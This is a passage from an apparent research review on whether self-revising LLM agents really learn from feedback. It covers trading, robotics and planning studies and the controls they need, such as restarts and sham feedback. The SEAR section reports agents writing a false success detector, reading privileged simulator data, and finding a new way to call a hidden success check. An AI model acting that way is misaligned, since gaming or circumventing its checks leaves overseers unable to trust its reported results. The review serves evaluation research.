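One published example casts some doubt on the diagnoses. On 16 May 2025, the agent predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would rise 5%, after a gain of 16.1% in the previous five days, and the stock fell 2.8%. The diagnosing call found the same pattern, optimism about stocks that had already risen, on 17 of the 20 worst days, and the reviser responded by discounting such news more heavily. But the call was given only bad days. Technology stocks were rising strongly that year, so the same optimism may have been just as common on the best days. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues show the reviser changing the same rule for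 the same group of stocks into the trend-following rule described earlier, which gives nearly the opposite advice. The two edits may belong to different rounds or periods, but they can't both describe a lasting pattern in these stocks.

The 12.1% loss from free rewriting raises doubts about how well the gate selects revisions. The program treats the initial rules as the best version until a revision earns more in the validation month. If no free-form prompt had done so, the agent would have entered the test with its initial rules and earned about as much as the static agent. In at least one period, then, a rewritten prompt must have beaten the initial rules in validation and done badly in the test, so one month of returns predicted the next two poorly. The full system uses the same gate, and its good result may owe more to the quality of its edits than to the selection among them.

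This result also doesn't show that free-form revision fails in general. FinCon, an earlier trading agent that revises its investment beliefs in ordinary prose, averaged 15.9% with GPT-4o-mini in the same tests. It beat SHARP on biotech stocks, 18.8% to 12.7%.

The static agent traded with one set of rules, while the self-revising agent could try five revised sets and keep the best. In a fairer comparison, a model would write five variants of the initial rules without seeing any returns, and the static agent would use the one that did best in the validation month. A variant that happened to drop the discount on recent gains might have done much better than 7.3%.

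The choice of how much news to supply may also have favoured the self-revising agent. Chen and colleagues say in their main results that they used the validation month to choose how many days of news each base model would receive in each sector. In an appendix, they give three days as the setting for the main experiments and say that the static agent received the same news. They do not say whether the static agent's validation results influenced the choice. If only the self-revising agent's results counted, the static agent traded with a setting tuned for a different agent. The experimenters could avoid this by using three days throughout or by tuning each agent separately in the same way.

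### Revising during the test

SHARP's rules stay frozen once the test begins, but the agent in *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) keeps revising while it trades. At the close of each trading day, it divides its money among 15 large US companies and cash. Every five trading days, a reviser running on the same base model reads the agent's allocations, its reasons for them and the resulting returns, then rewrites the agent's prompt without a validation gate to check the new version.

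Trading is a hard setting for learning. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents an earlier trading agent with a revisable prompt, notes that rewards are late and noisy and that each decision affects the next. After five days, a self-revising agent can hardly tell whether poor results came from its method or from an unlucky week.

Kim and colleagues tested two matched pairs of agents. Both agents in the first pair could look up prices, search for news and run Python code, while both in the second had no tools and received prices and news in the prompt. Each test lasted about a month, and each figure below is the average percentage return over three runs.

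| Month | Base model | Static, with tools | Revising, with tools | Static, no tools | Revising, no tools |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 3.30 | 5.10 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| April 2025 | GPT-5-mini | −4.71 | −6.60 | −5.06 | −7.58 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 4.86 | 6.84 | 4.15 | 3.80 |
| November 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | −2.24 | −1.07 | −1.73 | −2.16 |
| February 2026 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.29 | 2.92 | −1.83 | −1.38 |
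| April 2026 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.73 | 3.69 | 11.64 | 10.50 |

With tools, the self-revising agent earned a higher return than the static agent in four of six months, and its return was 0.44 points higher on average. Without tools, its return was lower in five of six months, and 0.68 points lower on average. The results may differ because a prompt that governs tool use gives the agent more to improve. In the GPT-5-mini tests, the static agent ran code about once a day, while the self-revising agent ran it 2.6 to 4.5 times a day, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Testing a static agent told to run four analyses a day would show how much.

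The three runs in each month covered the same market, so they differ only through the model's randomness. They can't show whether the result would hold in another month, and a single event can largely determine a month's result. On 24 January 2025, the static agent with tools held 10.7% of its money in Nvidia, and the self-revising agent held 2.9%. Nvidia fell 17.0% on the next trading day. The self-revising agent finished that day 1.08 points ahead, more than half of its 1.80-point lead for January. The timing of the crash was luck, although the agent's lower holding followed from its revised prompt, which favoured longer-term evidence and smaller positions in volatile stocks.

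In both Aprils, the self-revising agent held much more cash. In April 2025, when the market fell sharply and then recovered, cash made up 27.1% of its portfolio, compared with 17.1% for the static agent with tools. In April 2026, when stocks rose strongly, its cash share was 40.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that it missed part of the gains in both months. In 2025, it seems to have drawn a lesson from a bad week just before conditions changed.

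Results also depend on how often the reviser acts. Over the three GPT-5-mini months, the agent with tools earned an average of 0.16% with daily revision, 0.97% with revision every three days, 1.78% with every five and 1.54% with every seven. The static agent with tools averaged 1.15% over the same months, so revising daily or every three days was worse than not revising. The main results use the five-day interval, which had the highest average return here, and they include these three months, so they may somewhat overstate the advantage of revising.

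Revision with tools also did better in a longer test of 50 trading days in autumn 2025, by 10.56% to 8.88%. This test overlaps with the September one, so it adds less evidence than a test on a new period would.

Another arm in the study has no proper static control. Its reviser, adapted from ATLAS, changes only the trading strategy, not the instructions for using tools. This agent's initial prompt already contains a strategy section, including a cash reserve of 5–10% and a limit of 35% on any one stock, but the static agent's prompt has no such section. The difference between their results therefore combines the effect of a better R0 with the effect of revising it.

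The two matched pairs compare an agent that revises from real feedback with a plain static agent, without any intermediate controls. Some revised prompts include a formula for turning risk and return figures into portfolio weights, which a capable model could have written without seeing any trades. To find out whether such revisions depended on the real feedback, Kim and colleagues would need to add a reviser that receives shuffled returns.

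Researchers can avoid the noise of the market by replaying the same recorded situation under old and new rules. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did this with Steward, a group of agents that traded in a simulated account for five months. The study also reran the old prompt on the same inputs to measure how much its answers varied by chance. One proposed lesson told the agent to buy less when there was strong negative news. The system's own checks had rejected the lesson for being too long, and in the replay it changed no position by more than rerunning the old prompt did.

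The system did adopt a second lesson, that the agent reviewing each day's trading should recommend a decision when the same missed opportunity came up on three or more evenings. With the lesson in its prompt, the agent made such a recommendation in 5 of 20 replays where the lesson applied, compared with none of 20 under the old prompt. It noticed no more of the recurring misses than before, because its input didn't include a count of past ones. The live trading record could not have isolated the lesson's effect, because the operators had changed other prompts too. Replay could isolate it, but only as a change in behaviour, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that replaying 14 to 20 inputs can't show which version earns more.

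### Changing the weights as well

All of these trading agents keep the same base model throughout. Two other studies let the model's weights change, making it possible to test what text adds to an agent that also learns this way.

Ye and Yu (2026), in *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, trained agents on AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Their training method, GRPO, has the model try the same task several times and adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. Their full system, JERP, also uses these attempts to revise a list of rules. Each task has its own list, which starts empty. A separate model with fixed weights compares the attempts with earlier successes and edits the list much as in ExpeL, but it can also merge rules.

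Over three runs, JERP completed an average of 61.5% of AlfWorld tasks after training, compared with 57.8% for GRPO without rules. On WebShop, the averages were 64.1% and 56.2%. JERP did better on AlfWorld tasks that involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object, or moving two objects, but worse on those that involve only placing or examining one.

Ye and Yu then tested a version that revises its rules once, near the start of training, and keeps them fixed while the weights continue to change. It improved more slowly than the full system and stayed below it, although they report this only as curves. Both agents have rules but only one keeps revising them, so this comparison tests the effect of continued revision more directly than a comparison between rules and no rules.

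Freezing the rules before training weakens the result. The base model completed only 4.1% of AlfWorld tasks at that point, so the fixed rules were based on a very poor agent's attempts. Rules written from the same model's attempts halfway through training, then frozen, might have worked as well as continual revision. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of more revisions from the effect of better evidence.

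The weights are a further confound. Better rules lead to better attempts during training, which change the weights, so the two versions end up differing in both rules and weights. To separate the effects, experimenters could test each version's final weights with no rules, the early rules and the final rules. JERP also makes extra model calls to write the rules and gives the agent a longer prompt. Ye and Yu include no arm that uses the same budget for more training, and none that revises from uninformative feedback.

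*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptation through the prompt, the weights, and both. It tested Qwen3.5-9B on a series of related tasks in each of four environments, 109 tasks in all, and repeated every series in five different orders. The agent attempted each new task 16 times before it could learn from that task, and its score was the share of attempts that succeeded.

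The prompt in this study holds transcripts of past attempts and their outcomes, with no written rules, much like the raw-history arm described earlier. The table gives success rates in percent for the policy with the highest average, which keeps one successful attempt per task until the space runs out. The weights are again trained with GRPO.

| Environment | No adaptation | Transcripts | Weight training | Both |
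|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairs to a code library | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Office and phone apps | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| Repairs to database queries | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

Transcripts raised the average by 20.6 points and weight training by 8.2. Together they added 22.8, less than the sum of the two, so the agent seems to learn some of the same things from both. Weight training added only 2.2 points for an agent that already had transcripts, not much more than the standard errors of the two averages (1.0 and 1.3 points). Under another policy, which also keeps failed attempts, weight training added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. A second weight-training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the outcome,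 scored 27.1% on its own, slightly below the agent with no adaptation.

Comparing the policies gives some idea of how much the feedback contributes. Keeping the best attempt at each task, even if it failed, produced averages of 43.5% and 46.3%, depending on how the program managed the limited space. Keeping only successes produced 49.4% and 47.9%. Filtering out failures therefore added between 1.6 and 5.9 points, while even the weakest policy beat the unadapted agent by 14.7 points. The gain from filtering underestimates the value of feedback, because the less selective policy also used scores to find the best attempt and showed outcomes to the agent. Still, much of the benefit probably came from information about how the environment works. In the office and phone apps, for example, agents with transcripts almost stopped looking up the documentation.

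Skipping familiar steps could also do harm. In the database tasks, agents with transcripts increasingly submitted answers without running a query to check them, and they gained only 4.2 points. When their weights were also trained, the agents went back to checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown the checks caused the higher scores.

The static agent in this study faces the same tasks in the same order, but it has a shorter prompt and no practice attempts. Adding an arm with equally long transcripts from an unrelated environment would separate the value of relevant experience from the effect of a longer prompt. The study also doesn't test whether written lessons would beat the 49.4% that the agent achieved by rereading its own past work, because no reviser turns the transcripts into rules.

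## Did feedback help, or only extra attempts?

In controlled tests, revising from feedback sometimes does much better than spending the same budget on fresh attempts, and sometimes does worse. A self-revising agent usually gets more attempts than a static one, so part of its lead may come from the extra attempts rather than from learning. Experimenters can measure that part with a restart control, a version of the extra-budget static agent that makes independent attempts and keeps the best one.

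### How revising adds chances

Agents such as Reflexion retry the task they have just failed, and each retry gives them another chance to succeed. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* reports that retries alone raised one agent's success rate by 14.9 points on MemGUI-Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate apps through the screen.

The extra chances are harder to notice when an agent revises lasting rules. Suppose the self-revising invoice agent, like the static agent, gets only one attempt at each held-out invoice. If its reviser wrote five versions of the rules and a validation gate kept the best, it still had five chances to get good rules. In a matching restart control, the model would write five sets of rules independently, without seeing how any of them performed, and keep the set that scores best on the same validation tasks.

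Simple probability shows how much extra chances can be worth. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.3, its chance of succeeding at least once in k = 3 independent attempts is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. It would therefore score about 66% with three attempts, without learning anything.

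The calculation assumes that the agent always recognises a successful attempt. If it picked one of the three at random, it would still score 30%. The calculation also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others, its average is still 30%, but three attempts raise its score only to 47%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it can't do. Experimenters therefore have to run the control rather than work out its score from the average success rate.

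### What a restart control isolates

Both agents use feedback to choose their best attempt, but only the self-revising agent also uses it to write the next one. Comparing them therefore measures how much revising attempts helps beyond selecting the best one. If they tie, feedback may still have helped both agents choose.

For three attempts at one task, the effect of revising can be written as a change in the later attempts' chances, from p to p′:

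1 − (1 − p)(1 − p′)²

If p is 0.3 and revising raises the chance of success on later attempts to 0.5, the agent succeeds 82.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for restarts. If a misleading lesson lowers that chance to 0.2, the agent succeeds only 55.2% of the time. An agent's overall success rate can therefore rise with every retry and still be lower than it would be with restarts.

*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that diagnosed and repaired formal descriptions of problems, which a separate program then solved. Picking the best of five independently written descriptions, using the same validation procedure, did about as well as the agent's repeated repairs.

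The two arms also need the same temperature, and it must be high enough for fresh attempts to vary. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared code repair at temperature 0 with independent programs at temperature 0.8. The result varied between models, and it mixes the effect of the error messages with that of the added randomness.

### Two studies from 2023

Some early reported gains from self-correction depended on the answer key. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and revise it up to twice. When the program stopped as soon as an answer matched the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, the model had to decide whether to change its answer, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%.

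On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, using the answer key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. Two rounds of random guessing among the untried options would have fixed half of the errors and raised accuracy to 87.9%, so the model's criticism of its own answers may have contributed very little.

Huang and colleagues also called for comparisons at equal compute. In their test, three copies of a model debated mathematics problems for two rounds, using nine responses per problem, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

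*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) applied the same test to programming. The models wrote a program, ran it against tests, explained the failure and wrote a repair. On a set of difficult problems, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten initial programs and one repair of each than with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse than with 22 fresh programs. A larger initial set is more likely to include a program close enough to correct to be repaired.

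Poor diagnosis was part of the problem. When human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the failures, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

### SEAR's five rival explanations

SEAR, the robot study by Wang and colleagues, extends these comparisons to agents that keep what they learn. An agent has one hour per simulated task, or two on RoboLab, to write a program that controls a robot arm. It runs the program in its own copy of the simulator, looks at what went wrong and edits the code. Afterwards, it can save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. The library holds more than written rules, but the question is still whether the saved experience helps.

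Wang and colleagues list five reasons why an agent's success rate could rise without any lasting learning, and they pair each with a control.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Three short attempts against one long session; sessions with and without a library |
| Familiar tasks | Scores on starting states the agent never saw, and on changed or new tasks |
| Privileged information | A sealed judge, which grades the finished program with data outside the agent's reach |
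| Luck | Three independent runs of the whole task sequence |
| A larger budget | Equal development time, with a record of tokens, simulator steps and processor time |

The sealed judge runs outside the agent's workspace and ignores any success that the program reports. Every five minutes, and whenever the agent submits a program, the judge tests the current version from ten starting states and reports the score. When time runs out, it tests the best-scoring version from ten other starting states that the agent has never seen.

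One experiment without the judge shows why outside grading matters. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 wrote its own success detector, which reported success on 699 later trials and was wrong on 91% of them. The agent saved the detector's verdict as a fact, and the saved verdict carried over to every later session. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

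The seal didn't stop agents from reading the exact shapes of objects from simulator files, which a physical robot couldn't do. It also left the simulator's success check available, and 47% of GPT-5.6-sol's graded RoboLab programs used that check to decide when to stop or what to do next. In a pilot where the researchers tried to hide the check, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol both found another way to call it within a single session. Every experimental arm had access to such shortcuts, but a library could also carry them over to later tasks.

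### One long session or three short attempts

SEAR's restart control, best-of-3, splits a session's time among three fresh attempts without a library and keeps the one with the best validation score. If an agent with a library beats this control, its lead is the gain from one long session plus the gain from the library.

The RoboLab results are below, with success rates in percent. Times to first success are medians over the long sessions that had no library and succeeded at least once.

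| Base model | Minutes to first success | Best of three 40-minute attempts | One two-hour session | Two-hour session with own library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21 | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3 | 88 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 36 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 59 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

DeepSeek's library score covers only 58 of the 105 tasks, on which it scored 26.6% without a library. For Kimi-k3, the long session contributes 23.7 points of the total 45.5-point lead, and the library contributes 21.8. For GPT-5.6-sol, both contributions are negative.

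Restarts did as well as a long session for GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash, whose first success typically came within 40 minutes. The other three models usually needed longer than a short attempt allowed. The difference between the two approaches was largest on a set of tasks with hidden hardware faults, such as a badly calibrated arm. Opus 5 typically needed 28 minutes for its first success on these tasks. It scored 96.7% in a one-hour session and 30.6% with three 20-minute attempts.

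An early first success didn't guarantee that restarts would do as well as one long session. On the same faulty hardware, GPT-5.6-sol typically succeeded after 11 minutes, yet the long session still beat the restarts by 5.2 points. Whether three restarts can match a long session depends on how likely each one is to succeed in a third of the time. If the long session succeeds 60% of the time, each short attempt needs to succeed about 26% of the time, since 1 − 0.74³ is roughly 0.6.

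A two-hour session's lead over the best of three 40-minute attempts is weak evidence that feedback helped. Kimi-k3 submitted a program in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions, because many of the short attempts ran out of time. The agent also edits in response to feedback during the short attempts, so neither arm has learning switched off. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as one of budget allocation.

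### What the library added

The comparison between sessions with and without a library is closer to a test of lasting revision, because both have the same time for the current task. Across 25 combinations of model and task family, the average gain depended on how well the model did without a library:

| Success without a library | Combinations | Average gain from the library (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
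| Above 80% | 8 | 0.9 |
| 30% to 80% | 15 | 12.0 |
| Below 30% | 2 | 3.0 |

Models above 80% had little left to gain, and those below 30% rarely reused what they had saved. The middle group's average includes a 46.6-point gain for Gemini-3.6-flash on the faulty hardware. Without it, the average is 9.5 points. The figure for the weakest group is based on only two combinations.

A run with a library is also an extra attempt, so it might solve a task the model had failed before by luck. Wang and colleagues checked this with tasks that a model had failed completely in two runs without a library. A third run without a library had some success in 22.5% of cases, compared with 32.5% for a run with a library. About two-thirds of the successes that seemed to come from the library would therefore have happened anyway, and the library accounts for the other 10 percentage points.

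On RoboLab, whether a library helped GPT-5.6-sol depended on the library's content. Its own library lowered its score, but one written by Opus 5 raised it from 46.9% to 60.6%, and one written by Kimi-k3 raised it to 55.7%. GPT-5.6-sol's library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, with few checks on the robot's grip. In the failures the researchers inspected, the model reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they failed in a new scene. Kimi-k3's library had more general routines for grasping.

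GPT-5.6-sol could therefore benefit from saved experience, but the library it wrote for itself hurt its performance. The 13.7-point gain from Opus 5's library isn't evidence of self-improvement, because a stronger model wrote the library and may have included knowledge that didn't come from feedback. The experiment also used only one library per donor model, so another library by Opus 5 might have helped more or less.

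### Verifier feedback on grid worlds

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer benefit from feedback. A language model writes a list of rules that ordinary code follows to control a simulated robot. The robot has to visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

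A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal without hitting a wall. The list of rules has to meet several requirements, such as giving the robot at least an 80% chance of reaching each goal. The PRISM verifier calculates the worst-case probabilities under the rules, so a lucky trial can't make a bad list look good.

In the feedback arm, the model writes a list for three training grids and then revises it for up to seven rounds. The verifier's report gives the probabilities that fell short and the positions where the robot is most likely to get into trouble. For each position, it gives the rule that applied and the risk of every possible move, but not which move is best. In one case, a rule allowed a move with a 15% risk of collision, and the model added a condition that excluded all such risky moves.

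In the restart arm, the model starts over from the original prompt for each list, with the same limit on rounds. Both arms run several series of rounds for each set of grids, choose the most promising lists by their results on the training grids, and try small automatic edits. The table shows the percentage of new cases on which the final list met every requirement, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model.

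| Tasks | First list, unedited | Restarts | Feedback | Model calls, restarts | Model calls, feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random grids | 76.2 | 77.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Grids with a shared layout pattern | 43.1 | 75.0 | 89.4 | 42.0 | 36.4 |
| Pac-Man, validation games | 38.9 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 59.0 | 49.3 |
| Scheduling for a Mars rover | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 | 63.7 |

Feedback beat restarts by 14.3 points on the random grids, a statistically significant difference, with almost the same number of model calls. Its similar lead on the patterned grids is less certain because the restart results there varied widely. The rover task was easy enough for restarts to solve completely. Neither method met the requirement on Pac-Man's longer test games.

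On the random grids, restarts raised training success from 50.0% to 75.0% but barely changed success on new grids. Choosing among many lists seems to have selected some that happened to suit the training grids. The verifier's report described failures in general terms, such as a risk of slipping into the obstacle's path, so a correction could work on any grid.

The restart arm lacked both the verifier's report and the model's earlier lists with their results, so the 14.3 points measure their combined value. Separating them would require an arm that revised its earlier lists without an informative report.

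### Why the results differ between tasks

Arya and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on deterministic tasks, including the code-repair study, in which fresh attempts did about as well as feedback. The difference may be because their verifier reports how far a list falls short. A list that reaches 79% when it needs 80% is worth editing, but a restart discards it.

It also matters whether a failure would happen again. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) divides robot failures into slips and traps. A slip is a small error in execution, such as a missed grasp, and the same action will often work on the next try. In a trap, the usual approach keeps failing. One of the paper's examples is a lock that opens anticlockwise, although most agents first try to turn the key clockwise. If an agent had a 1% chance of trying the other direction on each fresh attempt, 20 attempts would open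 the lock only 18% of the time.

Xie and colleagues designed LEAF's 40 tasks around traps so that blind retries would fail. Agents that remembered their failed attempts did consistently better than agents that started afresh. Revealing the hidden cause removed most of the strongest models' errors, so their main difficulty was finding that cause. The results show that feedback can be essential, but they don't measure how often ordinary tasks contain traps.

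The same method can help one model and hurt another. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts per task in a simulated online shop and a set of small computer-control tasks. All arms shared the same first attempt. The restart arm kept no memory of failed attempts, while the other arms wrote notes after each failure using Reflexion or adapted versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering.

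Across three models and two sets of tasks, Reflexion beat restarts in four of six cases, Dynamic Cheatsheet beat them in two, and Agentic Context Engineering beat them in five. In the online shop, Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. The agents cleared their memory between tasks, so these results concern learning within a task and can't show whether lasting rules would help.

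An agent that reflects on why it failed can get the reason wrong and persist with a bad approach. On 134 household tasks, an agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 that an agent without memory missed, but it missed 13 that the agent without memory solved. When Bai and colleagues hid the reflections at random before a quarter of the retries, the agent solved 81.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. The occasional retries without reflections seem to have let the agent stop following wrong ones.

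Weak models may be unable to use feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models did better with blind resampling than with self-repair at an equal budget, and test feedback hurt the smallest ones. Stronger models don't always benefit either. *InteractBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 70.5% of programming problems with hidden information when given five independent attempts, and 67.7% when given five rounds of refinement. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that feedback guides a model well if the model knows the target programming language well, but otherwise makes its proposals unstable.

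Revision seems to help more when the feedback is specific. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested agents that write code to call other software, using a rubric (a list of criteria) either to guide a revision or to score several independent candidates. One round of guided revision improved results more than generating four additional candidates did. Because both methods used the same rubric, this is good evidence that revision provided a benefit beyond selection on that benchmark.

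Some experiments are too noisy to settle the question. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found no effect of memory on whether agents completed a puzzle after a restart. But when the researchers repeated 15 of the retries under identical conditions, eight ended differently, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Which budget to match

Agents that make the same number of attempts can use different numbers of tokens. Suppose each attempt by the invoice agent uses 10,000 tokens, and a revision uses 20,000 because the reviser has to read the earlier attempts. With 60,000 tokens, a restart control can make six attempts, while the self-revising agent can make two attempts, revise its rules and make two more.

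If each fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time, six attempts give the control an 88% chance of success. To match it, the revision has to raise the chance for each later attempt from 30% to 51%:

1 − 0.7² × (1 − 0.51)² = 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

If the experimenters had given both agents four attempts, any improvement above 30% would have put the self-revising agent ahead.

Each unit of budget leaves something else free to vary:

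| Unit | Where it was used | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or graded candidates | Bai and colleagues | Model calls for reflection and revision |
| Model calls | Arya and colleagues | Length of prompts and answers |
| Tokens | Olausson and colleagues, as a second measure | Waiting time and use of the simulator |
| Development time | Wang and colleagues | Tokens, simulator steps and submissions |
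| Environment steps | Wang and colleagues, as a record only | Thinking between steps |

Olausson and colleagues repeated their comparison, counting tokens instead of programs, and found the same overall trends. This check is useful because a result that holds for only one unit may come from the choice of unit.

Time is a natural unit for robots, but matching it can leave other differences. In SEAR, each short attempt allowed up to eight submissions to the judge, so best-of-3 could make up to 24 while a long session could make only eight. Fresh attempts can also run in parallel on several machines, whereas each revision has to wait for the previous result. A company with a deadline might therefore prefer restarts even if they cost more in total. Restarts lose this advantage on a single physical robot, where a person may also have to rearrange the scene before every attempt.

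A larger budget can reverse the result. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared a feedback loop with OpenEvolve, which keeps a varied population of programs and builds on the better ones. The feedback loop led on seven of eight problems after 300 and 600 graded candidates, but OpenEvolve led on seven of eight after 1,000. On a maze problem with a maximum score of 30, the loop scored 25.8 to OpenEvolve's 19.2 after 300 candidates, but 27.1 to OpenEvolve's 28.3 at the end. OpenEvolve is not a pure restart control, because it builds on earlier programs, but its variety seems to have helped in the same way that restarts can. Reporting scores at several budgets would reveal such a reversal.

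A budget for the current task also leaves out time spent on earlier tasks. Before reaching RoboLab, a SEAR agent with a library could have spent up to an hour on each of 207 other tasks. That is enough time for two additional two-hour sessions on about 52 RoboLab tasks. Running three full sessions and choosing one by its validation score raised success there by 15 points, compared with an average gain of about 6 from the library. But an agent can reuse a library on any number of later tasks, while the additional sessions take another four hours for each task.

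## Does the agent use what the feedback says?

In some experiments, agents act on the content of their lessons, but in others they score about as well when irrelevant text replaces those lessons. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by removing the information from an agent's feedback or rules while keeping the extra text and revision steps.

Suppose the self-revising invoice agent scores five points higher than a restart control with the same budget. Its reviser may have learned from the message "purchase order number missing". But the lead could also come from the longer prompt or from general advice, such as reading every page, which a capable model could suggest without ever seeing a rejected invoice.

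Feedback can help only if the reviser turns it into useful rules and the agent then follows them. Researchers can alter the rules to test whether the agent follows them, or alter the feedback to test the reviser and the agent together.

### Five controls

| Control | Change to the invoice agent | Explanation that a lead over this control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty slot | The heading for lessons stays, with nothing under it | The instructions around the lessons |
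| Irrelevant text | True remarks about office furniture replace the lessons | A longer prompt |
| Corrupted rules | The real lessons stay, with key words damaged or reversed | The lessons' topic and vocabulary |
| Shuffled scores | The reviser reads each attempt with another attempt's verdict | Revising as such, and the reviser's general knowledge |
| Another run's feedback | The reviser reads the messages that a different agent received | A realistic stream of feedback, whatever this agent did |

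An empty slot is the easiest of these controls to run. In the Dynamic Cheatsheet test described earlier, Suzgun and colleagues kept the memory permanently empty by putting the words "(empty cheatsheet)" in its place. This control can't rule out an effect of extra text, since the slot contains almost none, and it also drops the model call that maintains the memory. Neither the extra text nor the extra call is likely to explain GPT-4o's 80-point gain on the Game of 24, which came with a program stored in memory. Having a memory was not enough by itself, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. The comparison also provides little evidence about outside feedback, because the model never sees the correct answers.

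Irrelevant text used as a control should match the real lessons in length and format. If it is much shorter, the two arms differ in length as well as content. Irrelevant text can also distract the agent and lower its score, which makes the real lessons look more helpful than they are. Adding an arm with no text in the lesson slot would reveal this, because the agent would score lower with irrelevant text than with an empty slot.

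Experimenters can corrupt a rule by damaging it or by reversing it. "Read every [ERROR] page" is damaged, but a language model can still work out what it means. The reversed rule, "Read only the first page", is clear but wrong, so an agent that follows its rules should do worse with it. That makes reversal the stronger test.

Shuffling the scores takes more care. In the invoice agent's first batch, the accounting system accepted 19 filings and rejected one. A random shuffle gives the rejection to the wrong filing 95% of the time, but even then 18 of the 20 verdicts are correct. The reviser would see the message "purchase order number missing" next to a correct filing and could still write a useful rule, because the message shows that purchase order numbers matter. To remove that information, experimenters would have to shuffle bare pass-or-fail verdicts or take the messages from unrelated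 software. They would also have to delete the accounting system's replies from the record of each attempt, because the reviser could find the true verdicts there.

It is simpler to withhold feedback from the reviser, as SHARP's arm without diagnosis did, but the reviser then also has less to read.

### Feedback from another agent's run

Giving one agent the feedback from another agent's run resembles the yoked control in animal-learning research. One animal's behaviour determines when a reward or shock comes, and a second animal receives the same rewards or shocks whatever it does. Because both animals have the same outcomes, any later difference between them comes from whether their behaviour controlled those outcomes.

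In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel. A yoked group received shocks of the same length, but pressing the panel did not stop them. The researchers then put the dogs in a box where they could escape by jumping a barrier, and many of the yoked dogs failed to do so. The yoked treatment was itself harmful, so the design also needs a group that receives no shocks.

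A yoked invoice agent would file its own invoices, but its reviser would read the verdicts and messages that another agent had received. Both revisers would get the same messages in the same order and revise equally often. Unlike two dogs, two copies of the same base model filing the same invoices will make many of the same mistakes, so the borrowed feedback will often be true of the yoked agent's work too. If the yoked agent does as well as the other one, the feedback may still be useful, even though it doesn't have to come from the agent's own attempts. In SEAR, for example, GPT-5.6-sol did better with a library that another model had built than with its own. To remove information about the tasks as well, experimenters should borrow feedback from a run on different tasks.

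### Real and sham feedback in numbers

Sham feedback looks like real feedback but carries the wrong information. Zou and Donz (2026), in *LARC*, compared real and sham feedback in a very small learning system. The system adapts numbers inside a model and has no written rules, but a test of written rules would need the same arms.

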